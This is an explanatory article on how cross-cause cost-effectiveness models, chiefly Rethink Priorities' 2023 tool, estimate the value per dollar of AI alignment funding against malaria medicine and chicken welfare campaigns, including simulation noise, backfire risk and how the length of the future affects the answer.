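# How cross-cause cost-effectiveness models set the tractability of AI alignment work

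## How a model puts a price on alignment work

An AI system is misaligned when it does not pursue the goals its developers or users intended. If the system can act on a large scale and resist correction, misalignment could lead to a catastrophe as grave as human extinction. Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make such a catastrophe less likely, and charitable donors fund part of it. Those donors could instead buy malaria nets or fund campaigns pressing supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens. A cross-cause cost-effectiveness model compares these options by estimating how much good each does per dollar.

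Most such models come out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with a given sum of money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built two of the models, estimates that only 2% of the movement's prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing specific projects across causes. The rest went into choosing a cause first and then looking for the best projects within it. Rethink Priorities argues that a donor who divides money between bed nets and AI research is already relying on some exchange rate between them, and that nobody else can check that rate unless it is written down. That seems right, though writing down a guess doesn't make it more accurate.

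### A common unit

A modeller needs a single unit to compare nets that save children, campaigns that change how hens live, and an alignment project that shifts a probability. The simplest unit is the life saved, which gives the same value to saving a toddler and saving an eighty-year-old. Life-years account for the time each person has left. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, also counts non-fatal illness. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, describes a DALY as roughly a year of healthy life lost, so averting one is a benefit.

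Rethink Priorities reports the results of its 2023 model in DALYs averted, or their equivalent, per $1,000. According to its *Methodology*, its 2026 model first estimates each cause's effects in that cause's own unit, such as human life-years or years of chicken suffering averted, and only later applies the weights that make these estimates comparable.

The exchange rates are chosen, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave its current one in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Every dollar it spends on global health should do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, or every $100 should save a year of healthy life. A healthy year therefore counts as much as giving that person $100,000. An earlier Open Philanthropy framework used $50,000, so a health grant's score relative to cash could double even if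 the grant's effects stayed the same.

### The two usual comparators

The health figures in the comparison nearly always come from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists the average cost of saving a life through grants made in 2022–2024 as $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for malaria nets.

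GiveWell (2024) gives a worked example of how such a figure is calculated. In Nigeria, $3,000 buys 2,189 monthly courses of malaria medicine at $1.37 each, enough to protect 498 young children through one high-transmission season. Without the medicine, GiveWell would expect 4.1 malaria deaths a year among those children and the older ones around them, who also benefit when transmission falls. About 2.9 of those deaths would occur during the season when the medicine works. Studies suggest the medicine prevents 46% of these, or about 1.3 deaths. GiveWell lowers this estimate to 1.0 because it expects the donation to lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

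Some of those steps involve judgement, and GiveWell calls its own cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". Estimates can vary widely even within a single programme. In a podcast on vitamin A supplements, which it funds in more than ten countries, GiveWell put the cost of saving a life anywhere between $1,000 and $8,500. That cost is also likely to rise. GiveWell measures grants against the good done by giving cash to very poor people, and during 2026 it lowered the minimum it will fund from eight times that benchmark to six. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced a further large sum from Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, and acknowledged that more funding lowers what the marginal grant achieves. An alignment project that is as cost-effective as malaria medicine at 2024 prices would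 therefore come out somewhat ahead at 2028 prices, even if the project itself had not changed.

The animal work used for comparison is the cage-free campaign, in which charities push food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. *It Only Takes 50 Cents* (Mills and Sweeney, 2025) gives the formula that one such charity, The Humane League, applies to its own work. The charity multiplies the number of hens covered by company pledges by the share of pledges that companies kept and by its own share of the credit (set at 50%), then divides by the cost of winning and enforcing the pledges. The result for 2015 to 2024 is about two hens per dollar.

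That looks far below the range in Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, but the units differ. The Humane League counts hens, while Rethink Priorities counts years of chicken life, which requires assuming how many years sooner a campaign brings about the change. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* rejects that assumption, arguing that companies would not have changed without the pressure. Both estimates also describe past campaigns, and additional spending may achieve less per dollar.

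To express a benefit to hens in DALYs, a model needs a moral weight, the number that converts a benefit to an animal into a benefit to a human. (GiveWell uses the same term for how it weighs extra income against a death averted.) Suppose a dollar buys 10 hen-years, close to the 10.8 in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a year out of a cage spares a hen a tenth of a year of suffering. The campaign then averts the equivalent of one DALY for $10 if the moral weight is 0.1, or for $1,000 if it is 0.001. Malaria medicine costs much more per DALY than the first figure and much less than the second.

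Rethink Priorities' 2026 model splits this number into the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all and the weight it should have if it does. The split matters to a donor who dislikes gambles, because if there is a 50% chance that chickens feel nothing, there is a 50% chance that money spent on helping them is wasted. A risk-neutral donor, who values a gamble at its probability-weighted average, only needs the product of the two.

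### The chain behind an alignment estimate

Nobody can count the extinctions that an alignment grant has prevented. Modellers multiply their way to an answer instead, and although they fold the factors together differently, the underlying chain is much the same:

benefit per dollar = baseline risk × probability of effect × (chance of good × size of good − chance of backfire × size of harm) × value of what is saved ÷ cost

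Baseline risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody funds the project. The probability of effect is the chance that the project changes that risk in either direction. The bracket covers the cases where it does. In those cases the project usually lowers the risk, but it can backfire and raise it, for instance if a safety technique makes a dangerous system easier to sell and so speeds up its release. The chance of good and the chance of backfire add up to one.

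The malaria calculation has the same structure, with 2.9 expected deaths as the baseline and 46% as the effect size. It has no separate factor for the chance that the medicine does nothing, because the studies already measure its average effect.

Effect size often causes confusion because it can be relative, meaning a share of the baseline risk, or absolute, meaning a number of percentage points. Removing 1% of a 5% risk leaves 4.95%, while removing one percentage point leaves 4%, a change twenty times as large. If the effect is relative, someone who thinks AI catastrophe is four times as likely will find the same project four times as valuable. An absolute effect doesn't depend on the baseline, so two people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree on the project's value.

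Time enters the chain in two places. The duration of the effect is how many years the project lowers the yearly risk. The length of the future is how many later years the model counts as saved when humanity avoids extinction. Rethink Priorities separates these in its 2023 model, where a project changes the risk for a few decades at most but the future that follows can last much longer. Someone who expects a research result to be obsolete in five years can therefore still credit it with centuries of human life, if those five years were the dangerous ones.

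### An invented project

The numbers in this example are invented. A project costs $100 million. The baseline risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive is 5%. There is a 90% chance that the project has no effect. If it has an effect, there is an 80% chance that it reduces the risk by 1% of the baseline and a 20% chance that it increases the risk by 0.5% of the baseline.

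The bracket comes to 0.8 × 1% − 0.2 × 0.5%, or 0.7% of the risk. Multiplying by the 10% probability of effect leaves 0.07%, and 0.07% of a 5% risk is 0.0035 percentage points. Later estimates often give such quantities in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) or microprobabilities (one-in-a-million chances). The project's expected reduction in risk is about a third of a basis point, or 35 microprobabilities. For 8.2 billion people, that is 287,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $350 each.

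For comparison, GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 year and expects the grants in that total aimed mainly at reducing deaths to save 86,000 lives. The invented project's estimated cost-effectiveness is at least ten times that of any charity on GiveWell's list, even without counting future generations.

Changing one input at a time gives the following prices.

| Change to the invented project | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
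|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | $350 |
| 99% chance of no effect, instead of 90% | 28,700 | $3,500 |
| Baseline risk of 1%, instead of 5% | 57,400 | $1,740 |
| Chance of backfire of 40%, instead of 20% | 164,000 | $610 |
| Risk spread evenly over 20 years, effect lasting only 5 | about 72,000 | $1,400 |
| Effect sizes read as percentage points | 5.7 million | $17 |

In the second row, where the chance of no effect is 99%, the project costs about as much per life as vitamin A supplements, so it loses its tenfold lead. The comparison also depends on whether cost is measured per life or per life-year. If a child saved by supplements has 60 years left to live and the average person now alive has 40 (round figures, again for illustration), $3,500 per life is $58 per life-year for the supplements and $87 for the alignment project.

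It is hard to find evidence that distinguishes a 90% chance of failure from a 99% one. For the malaria medicine, researchers can compare children who took it with children who did not. Extinction happens at most once, and there is no control group. An evaluator can check whether a research team published or whether a developer adopted its method, but must still judge how much that lowers the probability of catastrophe. Rethink Priorities lists how much specific projects can reduce extinction risk among the uncertain assumptions of its current model. The choice between 90% and 99% decides the ranking, but a person could easily make it without noticing this, because both figures sound like modest, sceptical guesses.

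### Running the model many times

Modellers often handle inputs this uncertain with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a range of possible values, and a computer runs the calculation many times, drawing a new value from every range on each run. This produces a spread of results instead of the one figure a single multiplication would give. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model draws 150,000 samples and also simulates whether events happen in each run. If a project has a 30% chance of failing, it fails in about 30% of the runs and produces no benefit in them. The average is the same as if every result were cut by 30%, but the user can also see how often the money achieves nothing.

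The invented project almost always achieves nothing. In 135,000 of 150,000 runs it would leave the risk untouched, and in most of the rest it would shift the risk slightly without changing whether the catastrophe happens. On average, the project would prevent extinction in six runs and cause it in fewer than one. The figure of $350 a life depends on those few runs. A second batch might easily contain three runs in which the project prevents extinction, or nine, and the estimated price would change accordingly.

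More runs reduce that kind of noise, but they don't help with an input that nobody has measured. Somebody still has to choose its range, and Rethink Priorities concedes that this can amount to replacing ignorance with "a somewhat arbitrary distribution". Averaging also pulls the result towards the more optimistic estimate. Suppose a modeller cannot choose between a 90% and a 99% chance of no effect and gives each even odds. The average probability of effect is then 5.5%, and the project costs about $630 per life saved. That is far closer to the $350 implied by the 90% estimate than to the $3,500 implied by the 99% estimate, because nearly all the expected lives saved come from the half of the runs that use the 90% estimate.

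## Rethink Priorities' 2023 model and its AI misalignment projects

In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a free tool that runs in a web browser. A user picks a project from a list, changes any assumption they disagree with and gets an estimate of how much good the project does per $1,000. The list covers global health, farmed animals and threats to human survival. It includes two AI misalignment projects, a "megaproject" costing billions of dollars and a much smaller one.

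The tool accompanied a series of reports on the view, common in effective altruism, that a donor who maximises expected value should prioritise extinction risk over every other cause. Rethink Priorities wanted users to see how their assumptions affect the results, and warned that the tool was inadequate for definitive comparisons, but users still compared causes with it. In a conference talk on the same research, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) recommended the tool as a way of "structuring ignorance".

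### What happens in a single run

For each input, the user chooses the shape of a distribution, its limits and a range that probably contains the true value. The tool draws every input independently in each of the 150,000 runs, so a project that is unusually expensive in a run is no more likely to be unusually effective in it.

In each simulation of the megaproject, the tool draws a cost, say $15 billion, and an effect size. A random draw then determines whether the project does nothing, helps or backfires. If it helps, the yearly risk falls by some proportion for a few decades at most, then returns to the level it would have had without the project. Further random draws determine whether a catastrophe happens in those decades.

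Most runs end with no benefit, because humanity would have survived those decades anyway or because the catastrophe happens despite the project. In a few runs the project prevents extinction, and the tool counts the years of human life that follow as its benefit. In even fewer, the project backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, which the tool records as a loss. The tool also counts catastrophes that kill many people without causing extinction, which matters a good deal for some of the other projects on the list.

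The number of years that follow depends on the user's forecast, which divides the future into eras, each with a fixed yearly probability of extinction. By default, nothing after the year 3023 counts, and until then the Earth's capacity limits the population. Moving the cutoff later adds inputs, such as how fast people spread through space and how many live around each star.

The 3023 cutoff was a compromise. One commenter complained that a thousand years was far too short for anyone who cares about the whole future, and several times too long for the "common-sense" case for preventing extinction. A team member replied that they had been divided on the question and could have defended either perspective.

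The thousand-year horizon also applies only to the extinction projects. For health projects, Rethink Priorities took cost-effectiveness estimates from GiveWell and similar sources and put a range around each, without following the consequences through time. Another commenter objected that cash given to poor families can raise output in the wider community, by $2.50 for each dollar on one estimate, and might put the local economy on a higher growth path. The team answered that such side effects are hard to model and that the results would depend on which ones modellers chose to include. That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the extinction projects with an advantage unrelated to how well they work.

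The tool reports DALYs per $1,000 because the more familiar cost per DALY would be infinite in every run where the project achieves nothing.

### The two AI projects

The default megaproject costs between about $8 billion and $28 billion, roughly 20 to 65 times what GiveWell directed in its 2025 year. It has a 97.3% chance of no effect. In the other 2.7% of cases, it has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it. A backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good.

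These numbers fit into the bracket from the chain in the previous section. If a success counts as 1, the average effect when there is one is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.61. It would be 0.70 if the project couldn't backfire, so the risk of backfire reduces the expected gain by only about 13% for a risk-neutral donor. Multiplying 0.61 by the 2.7% probability of any effect gives 1.65%. The megaproject's expected value is therefore about a sixtieth of that of a guaranteed success, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the 97.3% chance that it has no effect.

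Backfire reduces the megaproject's estimated value so little because the default harm from a backfire is only 30% of the gain from a success. If the two were equally large, backfire would remove 43% of the gain, and if the harm were more than 2.3 times the gain, the project would be worse than doing nothing. Clatterbuck told her audience that the probability and consequences of backfire become extremely important for projects with realistic, modest effects on risk. The megaproject's defaults are consistent with her point, since the result depends heavily on the size of the harm. It is hard to see what evidence would support 30% over 100%.

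The Small-scale AI Misalignment Project is more likely than the megaproject to have some effect. If either project has an effect, the chance that the effect is bad is the same for both. If the small project succeeds, it cuts the risk "by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055".

The tool's wording is that the project reduces "absolute existential risk" by this factor, so the millionths could be an absolute cut in risk or a share of the existing risk. If the cut is absolute, a success is worth 1 to 55 microprobabilities. If it is a share of the existing risk, and that risk is 5%, a success is worth 0.05 to 2.75 microprobabilities, a twentieth as much. The second reading is probably right, because Rethink Priorities describes the tool as measuring effectiveness by the proportional reduction in yearly risk.

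The same problem affects the most quotable number about the megaproject. One commenter had objected to a "3% chance of success", which is the 2.7% probability of effect rounded up. When someone asked whether that meant a cut of three percentage points, the reply was that after several further multipliers it came to about a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century. The reply didn't specify whether the reduction was relative or absolute.

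Since 0.6% is a fifth of the 3% chance of success, a successful megaproject must reduce risk by 20%, in either absolute or relative terms. An absolute reduction would lower the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is impossible if the baseline risk is below 20%. A relative reduction would remove a fifth of the baseline risk. This reading also matches the way the tool defines effects, so 0.6% should be read as a share of the baseline. With a baseline risk of 5%, it comes to 0.03 percentage points, or three basis points, for the whole $8 billion to $28 billion. Even that is slightly too high, because the calculation left out the chance of backfire and rounded up the probability of success.

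### The ranking, and what would change it

Two early users recorded their results for the listed projects, the second in a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement. The table gives DALYs averted per $1,000. "GiveWell's bar" is the minimum that GiveWell required of its grants, and the "good health intervention" is an example well above it.

| Project | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| AI Misalignment Megaproject | 154 | 1,611 |
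| Small-scale AI Misalignment Project | not recorded | 1,718 |
| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 132 | 5,919 |
| Chicken campaigns | 719 | 714 |
| Good health intervention | 39 | 39 |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 | 21 |
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 2 |

In the first user's results, chicken campaigns are much more cost-effective than the megaproject, which is much more cost-effective than the best health work. In the second user's results, the megaproject ranks above everything except some of the other extinction-risk projects. The health and chicken figures are almost the same for both users.

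The first user also recorded that more than 99.6% of the megaproject's runs showed no effect. This surprised the user, who had expected a project almost on the scale of the Manhattan Project to have some effect in more than 10% of possible worlds. The 99.6% is higher than the assumed 97.3% because it also includes runs in which the project changed the risk but events turned out the same.

If nothing else changes, the megaproject's score is proportional to its probability of having an effect. The score is 154 at a probability of 2.7%. That probability would have to rise to about 12.6% for the megaproject to match chicken campaigns, fall to about 0.7% to match the good health intervention, and fall to about 0.4% to match GiveWell's bar.

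The first user's intuition of "more than 10%" is therefore close to the break-even point with chickens. At exactly 10%, the megaproject would score 570. A person could hold that view without being especially optimistic about alignment research, and slightly more optimism would reverse the ranking.

With the second user's figure of 1,611, the break-even probability drops to about 1.2% for chickens, which is below the default, and to less than 0.1% for the good health intervention.

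Other inputs can change the ranking just as much. In the first user's results, chicken campaigns are 4.7 times as cost-effective as the megaproject, so the megaproject would also match them if it cost about $4 billion instead of $18 billion, or if chickens' moral weight were 4.7 times lower. The default weight comes from Rethink Priorities' own research on animal welfare, and many people would choose a lower one. They might not notice that this choice settles the comparison with AI even if they have no opinion about AI.

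The default chance of having no effect also differs sharply across the extinction projects. It is 60% for the portfolio of biorisk projects, which costs $15 million to $30 million and aims to prevent catastrophic pandemics. If the AI megaproject had the same chance, its score would be about 2,300, more than three times that of chicken campaigns. There may be good reasons to think alignment is harder to influence than pandemics, and how the AI megaproject ranks against chicken campaigns depends on how strong those reasons are.

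### How much of a score is luck

The most extreme 150 of the first user's 150,000 runs produce more than four-fifths of the megaproject's estimated benefit. When the tool excludes them and averages only the middle 99.9% of runs, the score falls from 154 to 27, below that of the good health intervention. When it averages only the middle 99%, the score is zero.

Removing the default cutoff makes this much worse. Rethink Priorities found that when the tool allowed a long future, the average for extinction projects swung between positive and negative from one batch of 150,000 runs to the next, and stabilised only after billions of runs. The team explained in the comments that people spreading outwards in every direction fill a volume that grows with the cube of time, and that over 50,000 years a 1% difference in the growth rate produces an enormous difference in population. One run with exceptionally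 fast expansion can then outweigh all the others, and if the project backfired in that run, the average is negative.

The team's rule of thumb was that if a quarter of the cases are backfires, about a quarter of the batches will have a negative average. The proportion should be lower for the megaproject, because its backfires are rarer and weaker than its successes. They would cause about 9 extinctions for every 70 that its successes prevent, so roughly one batch in nine would have a negative average.

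With the default cutoff, no single run can be worth that much, and chance affects the results more for cheap projects than for expensive ones. Preventing extinction saves at most about 8 trillion life-years if the population stays at today's level for a thousand years. One such success in 150,000 runs adds about 55 million DALYs to the average. That is 3 DALYs per $1,000 for an $18 billion project, but about 2,400 per $1,000 for a biorisk portfolio costing $22.5 million. If the tool counts every run equally, two or three more successful runs would be enough to explain why one user got 132 for that portfolio and the other got 5,919.

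Chance doesn't explain the gap between 154 and 1,611 nearly as well. On the same assumptions, a score of 154 means that the megaproject prevented about 50 more extinctions than it caused, and chance would typically change that number by less than a fifth. A tenfold difference looks more like a change in the settings, and a team member had told commenters that the team would probably update some of the example projects soon. The second user warned that the extinction results changed from run to run, but thought the order of magnitude was right.

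The problem is worse for the Small-scale AI Misalignment Project. Even if it always succeeded, on the more generous reading of its effect, it would prevent at most about eight extinctions in 150,000 runs, and it could easily prevent none. Its recorded score of 1,718, slightly higher than the megaproject's, is therefore very weak evidence about whether small projects are more cost-effective than large ones.

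To get round the problem, one commenter proposed calculating the project's effect on the probability of extinction separately and using the simulation only for the value of avoiding extinction, so that no run would be wasted. Another asked why the tool needed simulation at all, since much of it just multiplies uncertain quantities together. A developer who had worked on the tool replied that the team had lacked the capacity to build a reliable alternative. He later wrote some of the code for one in his spare time, but much of the existing tool depended on having samples. The team planned to let users run billions of simulations.

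### Is 2.7% too low?

The commenter who quoted the 3% thought that spending more than $8 billion should give better odds, and that the small project's effect was too small. Derek Shiller, who wrote the announcement, defended the low figure, saying the team was "somewhat bearish" on what money can do by itself.

Shiller argued that money helps only if alignment is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is very hard, no amount of money will solve it in time, especially given how fast AI is developing. If it is easy, other people will solve it without the extra money. Even if money produced a solution, developers would still have to adopt it, and Shiller thought the political obstacles to that were daunting. He added that the odds of success depend on who is paying. A billionaire with no connection to the field might find it harder to get expertise and cooperation than an insider or the federal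 government would.

The argument gives a good reason to expect a probability well below 100%, but reaching 2.7% requires more assumptions. As an invented example, suppose solving alignment could cost anywhere from $100 million to $100 trillion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Other funders will spend $10 billion, and the megaproject raises the total to $28 billion. The extra money is decisive only if the true cost lies between those two figures, which has a probability of about 7%. If developers then have a one-in-three chance of adopting the solution, the probability of success is about 2.5%.

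That is close to the default, but the result depends on how much other funders spend. If they were going to spend only $1 billion, the same $18 billion would have about a 7% chance of success. In the example, research is also worthless unless it solves the whole problem. But a project could reduce the risk without solving alignment, by making dangerous systems somewhat easier to detect or giving developers a little more time. Someone who expects most of the benefit to come from partial progress has good reason to choose a higher probability of effect, though probably with a smaller effect size.

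The two inputs have to be set together, because a 2.7% chance of removing a fifth of the risk is worth exactly as much as a 27% chance of removing a fiftieth of it. One commenter argued that the chance of no effect should be zero, because almost any project will change the risk by some tiny amount. Shiller answered that "no effect" in the tool means that no disaster was averted, and that side effects too small to predict would only add noise. The commenter eventually accepted the design, since a user can put the uncertainty in either input.

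This weakens the complaint that a 3% chance of having an effect is too low for $8 billion, although the figure does sound low on its own. If the 0.6% calculation is right, the 3% is paired with an assumption that a successful project removes at least a fifth of all the existential risk it addresses, which is a very large effect. Rethink Priorities considered it implausible that any single project, even a billion-dollar one, would remove a significant portion of the risk from a given threat. A critic who wants a higher probability should say whether they would keep the effect size, because the megaproject's score rises in proportion if they keep it and stays the same if they lower it to match.

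Shiller conceded that the megaproject should perhaps have a somewhat higher chance of making a difference and a lower chance that the difference is good, because a few billion dollars is "likely to shake things up". These changes could raise or lower the megaproject's score, depending on their size. If the probability of effect tripled to 8.1% and the chance of a good effect fell from 70% to 50%, the score would rise from 154 to about 265. If the chance of a good effect fell to 30% instead, the score would be about 68. In both cases the megaproject would still rank between the good health intervention and chicken campaigns, but it would look much worse to a donor who is averse to causing harm.

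Another commenter noticed that the megaproject was less likely to have an effect than the small project, and argued that a larger project should have a lower chance of doing nothing and a higher chance of both success and backfire. The team agreed. One possible defence of the defaults is that a small project needs to achieve much less to count as having an effect, since its successes are measured in millionths. The team did not make this defence, and it would still leave a donor unable to compare the two probabilities directly.

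### Defaults that nobody stood behind

The second user pointed out that a small project to prevent natural disasters scored 1,558, about the same as the two AI misalignment projects. Yet 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people in effective altruism, ranked AI safety research as its top career path, while the risk of extinction from natural disasters is arguably minute. The user concluded that the defaults for extinction projects deserved very little trust. In the same results, a small project on AI misuse scored 269,000, more than 150 times the score of the small misalignment project, which was probably nobody's considered view.

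The team explained the natural disaster result by saying that, over a thousand years, most of that project's value came from preventing disasters that kill many people without causing human extinction. They agreed with the user's broader point. They had originally meant the defaults to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion, but found it difficult to agree on the values and decided to "explicitly stand back" from them, intending users to enter their own.

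Disagreement about the most important numbers can change the ranking. Experts who disagree about whether a megaproject has a 3% or a 13% chance of having an effect also disagree about whether it is more cost-effective than chicken campaigns. The team couldn't settle such questions among themselves, but the tool couldn't run without a number in each field, so they entered numbers and it produced a ranking.

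One critic, who otherwise praised the project, said Rethink Priorities was underestimating how many people would keep the defaults, including some of the people it most wanted to influence. The critic thought the defaults for extinction projects were too conservative and far from the average view of people in effective altruism who had thought hard about the subject. The two sets of recorded results support the point about people keeping the defaults. Both users ran the list of example projects and wrote down the scores, and both said the extinction inputs deserved little weight.

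Rethink Priorities had announced that it would use the tool to help choose its own research projects. This worried another critic, who thought the tool's assumptions about the future could undervalue work on the long term by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Shiller agreed that the tool underestimated the value of the far future, but he thought the exact amount mattered less than it seemed to, because any user who expects a very large future population will get an enormous expected return on preventing extinction. Such a user still has to decide whether to accept a very small chance of success, and that chance stays the same even if the future population is larger.

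His reply works for a user who has already extended the cutoff, but not for one who has left it at 3023. The defaults matter a great deal to the second user, because with that cutoff the megaproject may score below chicken campaigns, and the difference between 2.7% and 12.6% determines which ranks higher.

The critic who expected people to keep the defaults suggested that Rethink Priorities commission values from researchers who could explain their choices. The team called the criticism fair and proposed letting users switch between several sets of defaults, each based on the views of different people in the community. Users would then have known whose guess they were adopting, though they would have had no better evidence about a $10 billion alignment project.

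## How long a reduction in risk goes on counting

The 2023 model stopped counting benefits in the year 3023. Without a cutoff, a modeller has to decide how long a benefit goes on counting. That depends on how long the project keeps the yearly risk lower and how long the future lasts after that.

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report in the same Rethink Priorities series as the 2023 model, varies both quantities. It extends a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Ord's model and Muñoz Morán's extension both treat the catastrophe as extinction and assume that nothing after it has value.

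### If the danger never passes

Ord's model divides the future into centuries. Each century has value v if humanity survives it, and each carries the same probability r of extinction. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², of surviving three (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

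Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors get this century's value and then face the same future as before, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The級 of risk, r, cancels out because doubling it doubles the risk the project removes but halves the length of the future it protects. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a five-century future, an expected gain of a tenth of a century, or 10 years. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth adds 0.2 points to the chance of a fifty-century future, which is also an expected gain of 10 years.

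Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this result to argue against believing both that extinction risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. In Ord's model, even a project that removed all of this century's risk would gain only one century. If the reduction is absolute, the gain is f × v/r, which shrinks as the risk rises. Removing one percentage point is worth 50 years when the risk is 2% a century, but only 5 years when it is 20%.

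In the basic chain of factors, a donor who thinks AI catastrophe is four times as likely places four times as much value on a project that cuts the risk by a given proportion. This holds only if the extra risk is confined to the present. If it recurs every century, it also shortens the expected future, which cancels the gain.

Thorstad's argument is about the length of the future, and a longer-lasting effect does little to answer it. If a project cut the risk by a tenth in every century, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/r, which is 56 years instead of 10. A permanent 90% cut would gain 45 centuries, but nobody has proposed a project that could achieve it.

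A gain of ten years is large in total because everybody receives it. The invented $100 million project from the first section lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0035 percentage points. If the total risk from all causes stays at 20% a century, survival is worth 500 years, so the project gains about 0.0175 years for each of 8.2 billion people. That is 144 million life-years at 70 cents each, compared with $58 each for vitamin A supplements on the same illustrative figures. Thorstad allows that some projects may be cheap enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today. His argument counts against the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically better than everything else, and a donor can accept his argument and still fund alignment.

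### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high also think it will fall. According to the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them, but if it survives this period, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 a year afterwards. Applied to years, the same formula values the future after this century at 0.9999/0.0001, or about 10,000 years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching that future. The project therefore gains 2% of 10,000 years, or 200 years, compared with 10 years under constant risk.

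For a dangerous period of N centuries, Thorstad gives the gain as

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

where S is the value of the safe future. The first term is the extra value enjoyed during the dangerous centuries. It can never exceed one century, and here it adds 2 years. The second term is the important one. It multiplies the risk removed this century by the chance of surviving the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, because a rescue now is wasted if humanity dies out in the next century anyway.

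The gain therefore depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If risk then falls to 1% a century (about 1 in 10,000 a year), Thorstad's table gives a gain of about 160 years for a dangerous period of two centuries, 90 for five and 40 for ten. For twenty centuries, the gain is roughly 10 years, about the same as if the danger never passed.

Whether a higher risk makes the project more valuable depends on how long the danger lasts. The product r × (1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk always makes the project more valuable. If it lasts five, the value peaks at a risk of 20% a century and falls beyond that. Two donors who agree that the risk is 40% this century can disagree about whether that is a reason to spend more if they expect the danger to last for different lengths of time.

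By default, the 2023 model stopped counting after a thousand years, which would reduce the gain in the one-century example from about 200 years to about 19.

### Twenty futures

Muñoz Morán models risk by year instead of by century, so that an effect can last for less than a century. In one example, the chance of extinction is one in five over the first hundred years, spread evenly, and then 1 in 10,000 each year until the universe ends in year 10,000. Halving the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 expected years of survival, while halving it for the full hundred years adds about 600.

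This result depends on the risk being spread evenly over time. If the whole 20% risk were concentrated in the next five years, the five-year project would also gain about 600 years. A short effect is therefore a serious weakness only if the risk continues after the effect ends.

The report then combines four paths for the risk with five for the value of each year. Value may stay at today's level or grow in one of four ways. Linear growth doubles it after one century and triples it after two. Over the same periods, quadratic growth multiplies it by 4 and then 9, and cubic growth, which is meant to represent expansion into space, multiplies it by 8 and then 27. Under logistic growth, value rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at a ceiling, as might happen after an economic boom driven by AI.

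The table shows what a project gains by removing one ten-thousandth of the risk in each of the next five years. The report calls this a basis point, but it is a share of the existing risk, so it is much smaller than a hundredth of a percentage point. The gains are converted into time at the world's present value.

| Path of the risk | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
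| Constant | 4.4 hours | 1 day | 9 days | 4 months | 180 years |
| Time of perils | 3.2 days | 11 months | 182 years | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 9 months | 147 years | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |
| Gradual decline | 4.6 hours | 1.1 days | 12 days | 7 months | 203 years |

Assuming a time of perils multiplies the gain from reducing risk by about 18 if there is no growth. With cubic growth, the multiplier is more than 100,000, because humanity then survives long enough for the growth to matter. In the time-of-perils row, the gain is about six million times as large with cubic growth as with no growth. The report's text gives this ratio as 11 million, but its table doesn't support that figure.

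A second dangerous period later reduces the gain by only about a fifth. A gradual decline in risk barely improves on constant risk, evidently because the default decline is so slow that humanity usually dies out before it becomes safe. A donor who expects only that things will get safer over time therefore can't use the time-of-perils figures. Values under constant risk are low except with logistic growth, where the boom comes early enough for people to enjoy it.

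Thorstad finds the same interaction between growth and risk. With constant risk and cubic growth, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 60 centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 million centuries if it is 0.2%. He also doubts that cubic growth will happen, because demographers expect the population to shrink and expansion on that scale would need people to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries. If the expansion started late, the cut in risk would also be worth less.

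A longer-lasting effect also raises the gain, but with diminishing returns. In the time-of-perils case without growth, extending the effect from 5 years to 50 raises the gain from about 3 days to 32. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only raises the gain to 76 days, because most of the danger is over by then. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects reduce risk for more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have done something similar later. If another funder would have produced the same safety technique five years from now, a technique that works for ten years makes a difference for only five.

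### The floor under the risk

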